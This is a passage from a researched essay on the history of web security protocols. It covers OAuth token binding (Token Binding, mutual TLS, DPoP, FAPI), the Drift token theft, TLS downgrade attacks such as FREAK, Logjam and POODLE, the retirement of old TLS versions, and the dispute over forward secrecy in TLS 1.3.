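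The timing of a requirement also seems to matter. Providers failed a MUST in the later advice about as often as a SHOULD from 2012. The later advice was still a draft in 2022, so its MUSTs had no formal force, which must be part of the reason. It was still a draft because the working group took so long to finish it. The OpenID Foundation, the industry body behind OpenID Connect, offered tests of whether a product follows a specification. Philippaerts and colleagues note that these conformance tests left out the new security advice because it was still an Internet-Draft. Slow work can thus leave a protocol for years without protections that hurried work omitted at the start.

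### Token Binding, and why browsers gave it up

The group spent the longest on the bearer token. RFC 9700 says servers SHOULD use sender-constrained tokens, and OAuth 2.1 keeps the same word. The only firm requirement is that public clients' refresh tokens be sender-constrained or change with every use. A server can therefore follow OAuth 2.1 and still issue bearer access tokens.

Token Binding was the most ambitious attempt to change this, because it covered the cookies that keep people logged in to websites as well as OAuth tokens. The browser creates a key for each site and proves that it holds the key by signing data from the TLS connection. The site ties its cookie or token to that key and rejects it on any connection where the browser can't give the same proof. Chrome's developers announced in *Intent to Ship* that they planned to turn the feature on by default in Chrome 52, released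 in 2016.

*Intent to Remove* (Harper, 2018) announced on 1 August 2018 that Chrome would delete its code for Token Binding, which had been off by default for more than two years. The IETF published the finished Token Binding standards two months later. Chrome's team had weighed the security benefit against the work involved, the risk of breaking websites and the low level of adoption. Fewer than one in 10,000 secure requests used the feature, but this is weak evidence about demand, since people had to find the setting and turn it on themselves.

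The compatibility objections were more substantial. Browser extensions and developer tools routinely copy cookies and tokens, and Token Binding would have broken them because the copies would no longer work. The Chrome team also did not consider it the browser's job to protect users against malware running on their computers, the threat Token Binding's supporters mentioned most. Brian Campbell, who later co-wrote DPoP, was among those who begged the team to reconsider.

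A manager responsible for networking in Microsoft's Edge browser gives further reasons in text/plain's *Protecting Auth Tokens* (2023). Chrome's original version stored the secret key in a plain file next to the cookies, so a program that could steal one could steal the other. Keeping the key in a computer's security chip would have solved this, but some chips were so slow that pages could take dozens of seconds longer to load. Many web servers did not support Token Binding, and it failed wherever a company inspected its employees' encrypted traffic. Such inspection is more common in the heavily regulated firms that most wanted the protection.

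Large websites often hand TLS to separate machines, and a participant in the FAPI working group objected in *Only one method to Token Bind AT rather than two?* that the application behind those machines then can't access the TLS information it needs for Token Binding. The group later agreed in *Remove references to OAuth Token Binding* to take Token Binding out of its specifications because no interoperable implementations existed. Google also removed the code from its TLS library, BoringSSL, explaining in *Remove draft tokbind implementation*, "We didn't end up deploying this." Edge kept the feature for sites that a company's administrators had chosen, then removed it in version 130.

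Lock-in explains what happened to Token Binding better than Google's interests as a browser vendor do. Browsers and websites each gained almost nothing from adding it until the other did too, and both had to do the work up front. Google's decision did most of the damage, but Google had also invested in the feature for years, and its stated reasons match the problems that people at Microsoft and in the FAPI group ran into.

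### Mutual TLS and DPoP

Mutual TLS uses older technology. In an ordinary TLS connection, only the server presents a certificate, a signed file that links its name to its public key. In mutual TLS, the client also presents one and proves it holds the matching private key. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the client's certificate in the token, and the resource server rejects the token if it arrives over a connection that uses a different client certificate.

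This works well between two companies' servers, whose staff can install and renew certificates, but poorly for consumer software. One reader of text/plain's article recalled an online bank that had asked its customers to install certificates, with poor results. None of the 100 providers tested in 2022 supported either Token Binding or mutual TLS for OAuth.

DPoP moves the proof from the TLS connection into the web request, so the proof still works when a separate machine handles TLS. The client can also generate its own key and needs no certificate. These are advantages over the two earlier methods, but DPoP arrived almost 11 years after the bearer token, when many clients and servers already depended on bearer tokens. The 2022 tests came too early to cover DPoP, and there seems to be no comparable public count of how many providers support it today.

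### The theft of the Drift tokens

In August 2025 attackers spent about ten days using stolen bearer tokens to copy data from Salesforce accounts, where companies keep records about their customers. The tokens came from Drift, a chat assistant for company websites that belongs to Salesloft, a maker of sales software. Many of Drift's customers had connected it to Salesforce, so it was an OAuth client that held tokens for a large number of organisations. Google's security researchers estimated that the campaign might have reached more than 700 organisations, and Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, which all sell security products, confirmed that they were among them.

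The attackers did not need anyone's password or a second login step, because each token stood for a login that had already happened. Salesloft and Salesforce cut off access by revoking all of Drift's tokens.

Sender-constrained tokens would have helped only if the attackers had not also stolen the keys. According to Salesloft, the attackers had entered the cloud systems where Drift ran. If Drift had stored its private keys there as ordinary files, it would have repeated the mistake in Chrome's version of Token Binding. Keys in protected hardware would have been much harder to copy, although an intruder might still have used them from inside Drift's systems. A simpler restriction worked for Okta, an identity company that also used Drift. Okta reported that the attackers tried to use a stolen token to access its Salesforce account but failed because the account accepted connections only from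 approved network addresses.

In *Implicit Risk*, Gowdru argues that recent token thefts reflect poor implementation and oversight rather than a failure of the protocol. Gowdru advises companies to keep track of connected applications, grant them as little access as possible and watch for unusual use. This advice is sensible, and narrower access would have limited what the Drift attackers could copy. But the protocol is also partly to blame, because it lets anyone who holds a token use it, so one supplier's mistake could expose hundreds of other companies. Gowdru also recommends PKCE, which would not have helped here because it protects the one-time codes that are exchanged for tokens, and the attackers stole the tokens themselves.

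### Signed requests come back

A proposal now before the OAuth working group would bring back something close to the signatures that OAuth 1.0 had in 2007. *OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures* (Richer, Parecki and colleagues, 2026) builds on a general IETF standard for signing web requests. The client either registers a public key in advance or presents one when it asks for a token, and the authorization server ties the token to that key. The client then signs the method, full address and token of each later request, and adds the time and a single-use random value. The resource server rejects the request if the signature doesn't match the key, if the time is more than about 30 seconds old or if it has seen the random value before.

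The scheme can also protect the body of the request, which DPoP's signed statement does not cover. When an agent sends a payment, the body would normally contain the amount and the recipient. If the client includes a hash of the body in the signature, the resource server can detect changes to these details in transit. The draft says only that clients SHOULD do this, although a resource server may require it. When requesting a token, clients must sign a hash of the body.

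Progress has been slow. *Proof-of-Possession Tokens for OAuth Using JWS HTTP Signatures* (Backman, 2019) proposed a signed-request method from Amazon. Justin Richer, who had worked on the abandoned MAC token, submitted the first version of the current draft in June 2021, and that October the group's chairs asked whether to adopt it. Richer argued that the choice was between separate, incompatible ways of combining signatures with OAuth and a single way that worked across systems. As of July 2026 the proposal by Richer and colleagues was still an individual draft. Flanagan reports that it was the main subject of a working group meeting on 14 September.

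If the group adopts it, OAuth will have another method for binding tokens alongside mutual TLS and DPoP, with bearer tokens still available. Richer and colleagues write in a note in their draft that they want to help developers choose between the new method, DPoP, mutual TLS and plain bearer tokens. Having more methods makes it more likely that one will suit a given product, but also that a client and a server will each support a different one and fall back on the bearer token, which both support.

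### What FAPI takes away

Open banking lets customers give another company access to their bank account, for example so that a budgeting application can read their transactions. Before open banking, such companies often asked for the customer's banking password, a practice OAuth was invented to end. The OpenID Foundation developed FAPI, originally short for "Financial-grade API", for these connections. The foundation completed version 1.0 in 2021, after banks had begun using drafts, and the main security profile of version 2.0 in February 2025.

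FAPI adds little new cryptography. It mostly removes choices that OAuth leaves to each developer:

| Choice | OAuth 2.0 in 2012 | OAuth 2.1 draft | FAPI 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a user's consent becomes a token | Code, implicit or password grant, among others | Code grant | Code grant |
| PKCE | Did not exist | Required | Required |
| Access tokens | Usually bearer | SHOULD be sender-constrained | Must be sender-constrained, by mutual TLS or DPoP |
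| How the client proves its identity | A shared secret is enough, and public clients need no proof | The same, with stronger methods recommended | Mutual TLS or a signed statement, with no public clients |
| How the request for permission travels | Through the browser | Through the browser | Directly to the server, with only a reference passing through the browser |

The measure in the last row protects the details of the request. In ordinary OAuth, anyone who controls the browser can read or change them. A FAPI 2.0 client first sends its request directly to the authorization server and proves its identity. The server returns a short reference, which the browser carries instead of the request details.

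A developer who follows FAPI therefore cannot omit bound tokens for convenience. The drawback is that FAPI excludes any client that can't both keep a key safe and register it with each bank in advance.

### Who ordered it and who paid

Regulators required banks to do some of this. In 2017 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority ordered the nine largest current-account providers to open their accounts to authorised companies through a common standard, and to pay for the body that would write it. That body based its security rules on FAPI. The regulator could take action against a bank that missed its deadlines, whereas no one can take action against a website for ignoring RFC 9700. Brazil's central bank went further and made institutions pass the OpenID Foundation's FAPI tests before they could take part. The companies seeking access also had obligations, including obtaining certificates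 and looking after keys.

Requiring banks to open their accounts does not by itself produce a common standard. The European Union did this without choosing one technical standard, and several incompatible ones appeared. The UK and Brazil also required access, but they named a profile, found someone to pay for it and gave a regulator power over those who did not comply.

A test suite gives the regulator something definite to enforce. It acts as the other side of a connection, sends both correct and deliberately faulty messages, and checks that the product refuses the faulty ones. Some evidence suggests that such tests help even when they are voluntary. In the 2022 study, OpenID Connect providers, several of which held the Foundation's ordinary certificate, failed 26% of security tests, compared with 33% for all providers. Philippaerts and colleagues think certification may explain the difference.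 But the same providers still failed 16% of the mandatory requirements, so certification did not guarantee that they followed the rules.

The effect of outside pressure also shows up in the neighbouring field of online login. In *Best current practices for privacy-preserving OpenID Connect*, Sassetti, Sharif and colleagues (2026) surveyed 10,000 private login providers and 13 national ones, such as those that citizens use to reach public services. They looked for easy-to-add privacy features, such as giving each website a different identifier for the same person so that websites cannot compare records. On average, private providers had 15% of these features and national providers had 52%. Of the private providers, 84% offered only what the specifications required.

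Thirteen national providers is a small sample, and governments may care more about privacy to begin with. Many national providers have also had to pass a formal review to work across European borders. Still, the figure for private providers is some of the clearest evidence that optional protections go unused. These features required no change to the protocol, and they could be left out without any vendor opposing them in a working group.

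Besides enforcement, banks had the advantage that their interfaces for outside companies were largely new, so they had few existing OAuth clients to break. Some of FAPI's success therefore comes from its timing, and a regulator who imposed it on an established service would meet much more resistance.

### What formal analysis found

A strict profile can still contain mistakes. Daniel Fett, who later co-authored DPoP, led *An Extensive Formal Security Analysis of the OpenID Financial-grade API*, which examined an early version of FAPI before most banks had adopted it. The researchers built a mathematical model of browsers, servers and attackers, defined the security properties FAPI should have, and tried to prove that no attacker in the model could break them. When a proof failed, they looked for the attack responsible.

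The researchers found several attacks, which broke each of the main properties they had set out to prove. In one, an attacker who has stolen a sender-constrained token can't use it directly, so they trick the legitimate client into using it for them. The bank accepts the request because the client holds the right key. In another, the attacker gets a victim to start the process with a PKCE challenge that the attacker chose, so the attacker already knows the verifier when the authorization code leaks. The researchers designed fixes and proved that the corrected version had those properties.

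That proof covers only the version of FAPI and the attackers in the model. IETF's *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security BCP* (2026) describes a newer attack on clients that prove their identity with a signed statement, one of the two methods FAPI 2.0 allows. If such a client uses several authorization servers, a malicious one may be able to obtain a signed statement and use it to impersonate the client at an honest server. *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts*, a listing from mid-2026, includes a separate draft that corrects the rules for these statements. RFC 9700 therefore needed an update about 18 months after publication.

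The bank profile also suits AI agents imperfectly, because FAPI assumes that the client is a known company whose servers can guard a registered key. Zhou and colleagues point out that MCP clients are often applications on the user's own computer, which cannot reliably protect a secret, so FAPI 2.0 would exclude many of them. Such a client could still use DPoP to bind its tokens to a key it generated itself. A thief who had only the token could not use it, but the authorization server would have no proof of who made the client.

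## Weak options left in TLS, 1995 to 2021

OAuth relies on TLS to keep bearer tokens secret in transit, but for about two decades a TLS connection could end up with much weaker protection than both sides supported. TLS grew out of Netscape's SSL protocol. SSL 2.0 appeared in 1995 and SSL 3.0 in 1996, and the IETF published TLS 1.0 in 1999. Browsers and websites kept the older versions enabled so they could still connect to anyone who hadn't upgraded. This let attackers push up-to-date software back to obsolete encryption.

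### How a browser and a server agree on protection

A TLS connection starts with a negotiation called the handshake. Up to TLS 1.2, it works roughly like this:

1. The browser sends the newest version it supports and a list of cipher suites. A cipher suite is a named set of methods for agreeing on keys, encrypting data and detecting changes.
2. The server picks a version and one of the listed suites.
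3. The server sends its certificate and, with some suites, a signed contribution to the key.
4. Both sides compute the same secret keys.
5. Each side uses those keys to compute a code over all the handshake messages it has sent and received. If the codes show that someone altered a message, the connection ends.

Step 5 should prevent a downgrade, but it relies on the keys from step 4. An attacker who can steer the two sides towards keys weak enough to break in time can also forge the codes.

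A browser and a server should normally settle on the best option they both accept. Someone who can interfere with the network may be able to force them to use the worst one instead, so the worst shared option sets the real level of protection. To raise that level, at least one side has to stop accepting that option, because adding a stronger one leaves it available. Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues make the same point about TLS in *A Messy State of the Union*: if one party accepts only secure options, all its connections use secure options, whatever the other party supports. One strict party can therefore protect both, as long as its software has no bugs.

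### Export ciphers

Some of the weak options in TLS were deliberately weak. In the 1990s the United States restricted the export of strong encryption, so SSL 3.0 included "export-grade" cipher suites that limited some keys to 512 bits. TLS 1.0 still included them four years after the Danvers meeting, although it also required every product to include a much stronger suite.

Researchers first factored a 512-bit RSA key in 1999, and the US relaxed its export rules in 2000. TLS 1.1 deprecated the export cipher suites in 2006, but servers kept supporting TLS 1.0. The main browsers eventually stopped offering export suites, but many server operators left them on because an option no browser requested seemed harmless.

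Two attacks in 2015 exploited weak options that remained in TLS. Beurdouche and colleagues found the bug behind one of them, FREAK, with a tool that sent TLS libraries a correct series of messages followed by one that should not occur at that point. Many libraries accepted the last message when they should have rejected it. A browser with the FREAK bug would ask for an ordinary RSA key exchange and then accept a 512-bit export key. An attacker who broke that key could read and change the traffic. In *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, Adrian (2016) estimated that breaking one cost about $100.

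Researchers announced the FREAK attack on 3 March 2015. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned every public web server that uses TLS each day to see whether it accepted RSA export suites. Among servers with certificates that browsers trust, 36.7% accepted them on the day of the announcement, 6.5% a week later, and 1.8% by March 2016. Among the million most popular domain names, the share fell only from 9.6% to 8.5% in the first week. The large drop elsewhere probably came from a few hosting or network companies that changed a setting on many machines at once.

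Adrian also tested the browsers of people who visited the researchers' website. About 18% of 1.2 million page loads came from vulnerable software, although this sample is biased towards people who were worried enough to check. Of the vulnerable browsers, 7% identified themselves as Firefox, which did not have the bug. Other software on the same computer, such as an antivirus program, had probably intercepted Firefox's connections and negotiated its own. Adrian confirmed this behaviour in one such program.

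The second attack, Logjam, exploited Diffie-Hellman key exchange and did not need a bug in the browser. In this exchange, two parties share a large prime *p* and a number *g*. One sends *g*<sup>a</sup> mod *p*, the other sends *g*<sup>b</sup> mod *p*, and each can then compute the secret *g*<sup>ab</sup> mod *p*. The export version used a 512-bit prime. Under TLS 1.2 and earlier, the server signed these numbers but not the name of the cipher suite they belonged to, so a browser could mistake export-grade numbers for ordinary ones. Most browsers had stopped offering export suites but still accepted 512-bit primes.

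Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, found that most of the work of breaking a Diffie-Hellman exchange depends only on the prime *p*. After a week of computation on one 512-bit prime, they could break each exchange that used it in about a minute. In March 2015 they scanned the public IPv4 address space and the million most popular domains. Of the 539,000 popular sites that supported HTTPS, 8.4% accepted export Diffie-Hellman. The paper gives both 3.4% and 4.9% as the share of servers with trusted certificates that accepted it.

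Two primes accounted for 92.3% of the popular domains at risk. The more common one was built into the Apache web server from 2005, and about 564,000 servers with trusted certificates used it. Servers can safely share a prime that is long enough, but this default was too short and few operators had examined it, so an attacker could reuse one week's work against hundreds of thousands of targets. Browser makers responded by rejecting short primes.

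Neglect better explains why export ciphers lasted so long than lock-in does. Almost nothing needed them, and many operators turned them off within days of learning about the danger. The ciphers began as a response to government rules, which is not one of the three suspected causes, but they survived because TLS permitted them as an option.

### SSL 3.0 and the second attempt

Google researchers announced POODLE, an attack on SSL 3.0, on 14 October 2014. TLS already had a safe way to agree on an older version: a server that didn't support the browser's newest version would reply with the newest one it did support. Some faulty servers failed to connect instead. To keep those sites working, browsers retried with older versions, down to SSL 3.0 if necessary.

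A browser can't tell a faulty server from an attacker who interrupts the connection. *This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014) explains that an attacker could therefore make a modern browser and a modern server fall back to SSL 3.0. The check at the end of the handshake didn't detect this, because each retry was a new handshake, and in the last one both sides had agreed on SSL 3.0. A flaw in how SSL 3.0 pads encrypted data then let the attacker recover small secrets, such as a login cookie or a bearer token, and SSL 3.0 had no secure cipher suite to switch to.

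They analysed the protocol in their paper but did not count vulnerable servers. In March 2015, five months after the announcement, 31.5% of popular HTTPS sites still accepted SSL 3.0.

The researchers recommended disabling SSL 3.0 or, where that was impractical, having the browser add a marker to every retry. A server that receives the marker refuses the connection if it supports a newer version than the retry offers, because the retry should not have been necessary. *This POODLE bites* (Möller, 2014) reported that Chrome and Google's servers had used the marker since February 2014 without compatibility problems. The marker kept old servers reachable, but it protected a connection only if both the browser and the server supported it.

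Disabling SSL 3.0 in a browser would have protected its users even if servers changed nothing. Möller warned that doing so still caused "significant compatibility problems". Chrome nevertheless began testing the removal of its fallback to SSL 3.0 that same day, though Google expected the change to break some sites. The IETF prohibited SSL 3.0 in June 2015, more than 16 years after publishing its replacement.

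### When a strict browser is not enough

SSL 2.0 was in normal use for only about a year. The IETF deprecated it in 2011, but Adrian's scan data from early 2016 show 17% of HTTPS servers still accepting it. The conventional advice to server operators had been to support every cipher for compatibility.

In March 2016 Adrian and other researchers published DROWN, an attack that used a server's SSL 2.0 support to break connections made with modern TLS. If a company used the same private key for its website and its mail server, SSL 2.0 on the mail server could expose the website, even if they ran on different machines. Counting such shared keys, 33% of HTTPS servers were vulnerable, about twice the share that accepted SSL 2.0 themselves. After 25 days 28% were still vulnerable, as operators responded much more slowly than they had to FREAK.

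DROWN showed that one strict party does not always protect both. A browser that had removed SSL 2.0 years earlier was still at risk if the company on the other end ran a server that accepted it.

### Retiring TLS 1.0 and 1.1

TLS 1.2 replaced TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in 2008. The card industry set the first firm deadline for leaving TLS 1.0. In April 2015 the PCI Security Standards Council, which writes security rules for businesses that handle card payments, told those businesses to stop using SSL and TLS 1.0 by June 2016. That December, the PCI Security Standards Council (2015) postponed the deadline by two years after "significant feedback" from the industry and security experts. Paymentwall's *PCI DSS Updates TLS Migration Deadline Moved to June 2018* quotes the council's general manager, Stephen Orfei, as wanting to protect merchants, "but not at the expense of turning away business". Some card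 terminals could keep the old protocols after 2018, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Are You Ready for 30 June 2018*.

Orfei's comment is unusually direct evidence of a commercial reason for keeping a weak option. But the commercial interest belonged to merchants who might lose sales, not to companies selling TLS software. Browser makers, who were among those companies, later led the removal.

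In October 2018, Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla announced that they would drop TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in early 2020. Google's *Modernizing Transport Security* (2018) reports that 0.5% of Chrome's HTTPS connections still used those versions. Apple reported that 99.6% of Safari's TLS connections used TLS 1.2, according to SecurityWeek's *Major Browsers Kill TLS 1.0, 1.1*.

Acting together mattered because a browser that blocks a site on its own may lose the user to a rival. When all the major browsers block the site, its owner has to upgrade. A Chrome developer who approved the removal mentioned the value of "working in lockstep with other vendors". OAuth has no comparable group. Its clients include countless separate applications, so no four companies can end the use of bearer tokens for nearly everyone.

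Chrome phased in its warnings about TLS 1.0 and 1.1, starting with messages only developers would see, then a "Not Secure" label, and then a full-page warning. Thompson (2020), in *Intent to Remove: TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1*, reported that the share of page loads using the old versions fell from 0.68% in January 2019 to 0.3% a year later. About 850,000 websites still depended on TLS 1.0, including those of major banks and governments, according to *Browsers on track to block 850,000 TLS 1.0 sites*.

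The IETF formally banned TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1 in March 2021, after the browsers had acted. *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (Moriarty and Farrell, 2021) changed earlier advice that software SHOULD NOT negotiate these versions to MUST NOT. Both versions relied on SHA-1, a hash function that had become too weak, and gave software no way to select a stronger one for the handshake, so the only fix was to use a newer version. The document updated more than 80 other RFCs, including both OAuth documents of 2012. It also deleted statements that recommended TLS 1.0 as the most widely compatible version.

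Moriarty and Farrell acknowledged that some systems would no longer be able to connect. They left operators to weigh that against the security risk when deciding how quickly to comply, so even a MUST NOT had no deadline. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, had already removed many older options.

In the table below, the 2021 server figures come from the SANS Internet Storm Center (2021) and the 2024 figures from Kopriva's *Changes in SSL and TLS support in 2024* (2024). The scans cover different groups of servers, so small differences between the figures mean little.

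| Weak option | Known to be weak | Forbidden or deprecated by the IETF | When deployment fell | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL 2.0 | By 1996, when SSL 3.0 replaced it | 2011 | From 17% of HTTPS servers in early 2016 to 1.6% of web servers in 2021 | 0.25% of web servers, December 2024 |
| RSA export ciphers | From the start; 512-bit RSA broken in 1999 | 2006, in TLS 1.1 | From 36.7% to 6.5% of trusted servers in one week of March 2015 | 1.8% of trusted servers, March 2016 |
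| SSL 3.0 | October 2014 at the latest | June 2015 | From 31.5% of popular HTTPS sites in March 2015 to 7.2% of web servers in 2021 | 1.43% of web servers, December 2024 |
| TLS 1.0 and 1.1 | 2006 for TLS 1.0, 2008 for TLS 1.1 | March 2021 | From 0.68% of Chrome page loads in January 2019 to 0.3% in January 2020 | About 22% of web servers accept them, December 2024 |

The last row mixes two measures, whether servers accept an old version and whether connections use it. A server may accept a version that hardly anyone uses. Vumetric's *These truly are the end times for TLS 1.0, 1.1* (2020) reports that in February 2020, 61.5% of the 150,000 most visited sites accepted TLS 1.0 and 96.8% supported TLS 1.2. A modern browser connecting to a site that supports both would normally use the newer version. For *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*, Helme (2026) used up-to-date software to connect to popular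 sites. Of the 819,002 sites that responded, only 106 chose TLS 1.0 and none chose TLS 1.1.

### Who lost access

The main argument for keeping old versions is that removing them cuts people off. Someone whose phone is too old for TLS 1.2 can't open a website that requires it, and may not be able to afford a newer phone. Old systems remain common enough that *Thou Shall Not Pass* (2026) attributes much of the slow adoption of TLS 1.3 to them. Böck (2018) also noted in *The end of TLS 1.0 and 1.1* that it was debatable how serious the flaws in those versions were.

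This argument had an early success during the 2020 removal. Firefox dropped TLS 1.0 and 1.1 on 10 March, as COVID-19 was spreading. Less than two weeks later, Mozilla turned them back on so that people could reach sites with "critical and important information" (Mozilla, *It's the Boot for TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1*, 2020). Chrome then postponed its removal from version 81 to version 84, due in July. The old versions accounted for a fraction of a percent of page loads, but people urgently needed some of those pages.

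The delay was short, and Firefox disabled the old versions again on 30 June, with a button that let users turn them back on. Organisations that ran Chrome could keep them through a policy setting that Google planned to end in May 2021. Google scheduled the final removal for February 2022, after which users would have no way around the error page. There seems to be no public count of people who permanently lost access. The gradual removal gave site owners more than three years from the first announcement to upgrade, and most remaining use had stopped before the final step.

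The browsers' decision also affected old websites more than old devices. An old phone with an old browser can still connect to any server that accepts TLS 1.0. About 22% of the web servers in Kopriva's data accepted it at the end of 2024, half as many as accepted TLS 1.2. Those data cover everything that responds on the standard HTTPS port, including the settings pages of home routers, so they are weak evidence about major websites. But the largest sites also kept old versions for a long time. TechRadar's *Many of the world's top websites still support older, deprecated security protocols* describes a report by the security company F5, which found that the top 100 sites were more likely to support old versions than sites with much less traffic. The top sites may have done so because they had more visitors with old devices, but this is a guess.

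Once modern browsers refuse TLS 1.0, a server can usually keep supporting it for old phones without weakening anyone else's protection. Compatibility is therefore a fairly strong reason to keep TLS 1.0 on servers, but a weak reason to keep it in browsers that can already use something better. It does not justify keeping SSL 2.0, which endangered people who never used it. More than 422,000 servers still supported SSL 2.0 shortly before its 30th anniversary, according to Kopriva's *SSL 2.0 turns 30 this Sunday*.

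## TLS 1.3 keeps forward secrecy against requests for passive decryption

TLS 1.3 dropped export ciphers, which almost nobody still needed, and static RSA key exchange, which banks and other large companies used to decrypt copies of their own network traffic. In 2016 these companies asked the IETF to keep that ability as an option, but the TLS working group refused and published the standard without it in August 2018.

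### Two ways to agree on a key

Up to TLS 1.2, a server could use its long-term key both to prove its identity and to protect the secret behind each connection. This is static RSA key exchange:

1. The browser picks a random secret *s* and encrypts it with the public key in the server's certificate. Leaving out some padding, it sends *c* = *s*<sup>e</sup> mod *n*, where *e* and *n* make up the public key.
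2. The server recovers *s* = *c*<sup>d</sup> mod *n* with its private key, *d*.
3. Both sides derive their encryption keys from *s* and some values they have exchanged openly.

The server uses the same *d* for every connection, often for a year or more. Anyone who records the traffic and later obtains *d* can repeat step 2 for each recorded connection and read all of it.

Ephemeral Diffie-Hellman, the exchange that Logjam attacked, separates authenticating the server from agreeing on a shared secret. For every connection, the browser picks a new secret number *a* and the server picks a new secret number *b*, and both delete these numbers once they have computed the shared secret. The server's long-term key only signs the exchange. Someone who steals that key can impersonate the server from then on, but can't decrypt recordings of earlier connections, because they contain neither *a* nor *b*.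 This property is called forward secrecy. Most software now uses a version based on elliptic curves, which works the same way with different arithmetic.

Forward secrecy therefore depends on the server deleting *b*. A server that keeps *b* and reuses it is using static Diffie-Hellman, and anyone with a copy of *b* can decrypt every connection. The handshake still looks normal to the browser, which could only notice the reuse by comparing the server's values across connections.

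| | Static RSA | Ephemeral Diffie-Hellman | Static Diffie-Hellman |
|---|---|---|---|
| What unlocks recorded traffic | The certificate's private key | Nothing, once both sides have deleted their secrets | The server's reused *b* |
| Can a monitoring device decrypt a copy of the traffic? | Yes, with the private key | Only if it receives new keys for every connection | Yes, with *b* |
| Does it work with an ordinary TLS 1.3 browser? | No | Yes | Yes |

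### The banks' objection

The working group agreed to remove static RSA in spring 2014, less than a year after Edward Snowden's first disclosures about surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). The July 2014 draft no longer contained static RSA.

The financial industry objected more than two years later, in September 2016, when BITS, the technology division of an American trade group for financial companies, wrote to the working group's mailing list. Weimer (2016) quotes its warning that the change would "cause significant problems for financial institutions", almost all of which ran TLS inside their own networks. They decrypted that traffic to look for malware, intruders and leaks of confidential data, and to find out why systems failed.

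BITS wanted its members to still be able to do what they could with TLS 1.2, which was to "take a trace anywhere in our enterprise and decrypt it", as it put it in a message quoted by Kario (2016). A trace is a recording of network traffic. The companies gave copies of their servers' private keys to the devices that analysed these recordings. This is called passive decryption because the devices only read a copy of the traffic, without interfering with the connection.

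These were legitimate needs. The companies owned the servers, and some had a legal duty to supervise their employees' communications. The main alternative is a proxy that decrypts traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again, but a proxy adds delay and can interrupt a payment if it fails. EFF, the American digital rights group, suggested that companies log data on their servers instead, which would also let them leave out passwords. Server logs would meet some of these needs, but an intruder who controls a server can alter its logs without being able to alter a recording made elsewhere on the network.

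One participant, Ilari Liusvaara, told BITS that no standard would change to make passive decryption easier and added, "Don't waste your time." BITS answered that the method could be optional, with clients and servers each free to accept or refuse it, and that there was no technical reason to leave it out. It complained that Liusvaara seemed to assume everyone had the same requirements.

Others questioned whether the companies needed a change to the standard. Kario pointed out that they could reuse a Diffie-Hellman key on their own servers and update their monitoring tools. Weimer observed that cryptographic libraries had already begun to prefer ephemeral keys by default, which should have broken passive monitoring under TLS 1.2, and asked whether vendors had received complaints.

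Frantz (2016) predicted "a train wreck" whatever the IETF decided. Frantz expected public websites to soon accept only connections with forward secrecy, so companies that disabled it would lose access to them. Employees would then use their own phones to talk to customers, bypassing the monitoring that regulators required. Frantz advised the companies to move to systems that involve the computers at either end of the connection.

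### Two proposals fail at the IETF

In July 2017 the cryptographer Matthew Green and four co-authors proposed standardising static Diffie-Hellman for use in data centres. A company would create the server's secret value *b* centrally, install it on its servers and copy it to its monitoring devices. EFF explained that only servers would have to change, and that the result would look just like ordinary TLS 1.3 to a client.

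This made the proposal easy to deploy, but it also meant that nothing in the proposal could stop a public website from using the same method, and visitors would not know they had lost forward secrecy. The option BITS had described in 2016 would at least have let clients refuse.

Two of the co-authors, Russ Housley and Ralph Droms, tried to address this in a second proposal that October. A client would have to announce that it accepted monitoring. The server could then encrypt the connection's secrets for a monitoring device and send them with the handshake. Opponents feared that governments or network operators could make the announcement a condition of getting online, leaving clients no real choice.

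The working group discussed the second proposal in London in March 2018 and found no consensus to take it up. The IESG approved TLS 1.3 that month, and it came out in August as RFC 8446.

Under the IETF's rules, a group that can't agree on a change leaves its text as it is. The TLS draft had required forward secrecy since 2014, so the supporters of passive decryption needed a consensus to change it and could not get one. The OAuth working group was also divided, but Hammer-Lahav had already taken signatures out of its draft, so the supporters of signatures were the ones who needed a consensus, and OAuth lost that protection.

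The companies that objected could also keep using TLS 1.2 with static RSA inside their networks, at least until their suppliers or regulators stopped accepting it. Forward secrecy was already popular in TLS 1.2, and browser makers and large websites wanted it everywhere. The group would have had a much harder time removing passive decryption from software already in use.

### ETSI publishes the rejected design

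BITS took its request to ETSI, a European standards organisation. According to EFF, ETSI had been working on its own variant since 2017. It released this variant as Enterprise TLS, or eTLS, in October 2018, two months after RFC 8446 was published.

The eTLS specification differs from TLS 1.3 in two ways: the server reuses its Diffie-Hellman key, and its certificate contains a notice that monitoring is possible. ETSI (2018) argued that companies needed to decrypt traffic to detect attacks, solve technical problems and comply with the law. It said that eTLS would keep users from being forced back to older, less secure protocols, and that the notice would tell them who could see their data.

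The second claim is weak because an ordinary TLS 1.3 client ignores the notice and connects as usual, so a person using a browser would not see it. ETSI intended eTLS mainly for connections in which one organisation controls both ends, but a public website could also use it because ordinary clients can connect. The first claim is stronger, since TLS 1.2 with static RSA shares eTLS's weakness and has several others.

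EFF told readers to run from the new protocol and accused its supporters of undermining everyone's security so that a few banks could avoid updating their old systems. IETF participants complained that ETSI had taken up a proposal that had failed at the IETF because it was insecure. The IETF also formally objected that the protocol's name implied IETF approval, so ETSI renamed it Enterprise Transport Security (ETS). In 2019 the protocol itself was added to the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2019-9191 because it lacks per-session forward secrecy.

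No public count of ETS servers seems to exist. Internet scans could find the notice in public websites' certificates, but they can't reach the internal networks ETS is meant for. The absence of ETS from public debate since 2019 suggests that few organisations adopted it, but this evidence is weak because a bank has little reason to announce how it monitors its traffic.

According to EFF, ETSI had also asked NIST, the US standards agency, to delay its new TLS 1.3 guidelines and recommend eTLS. NIST published the guidelines in August 2019 and told federal agencies to support TLS 1.3 by January 2024.

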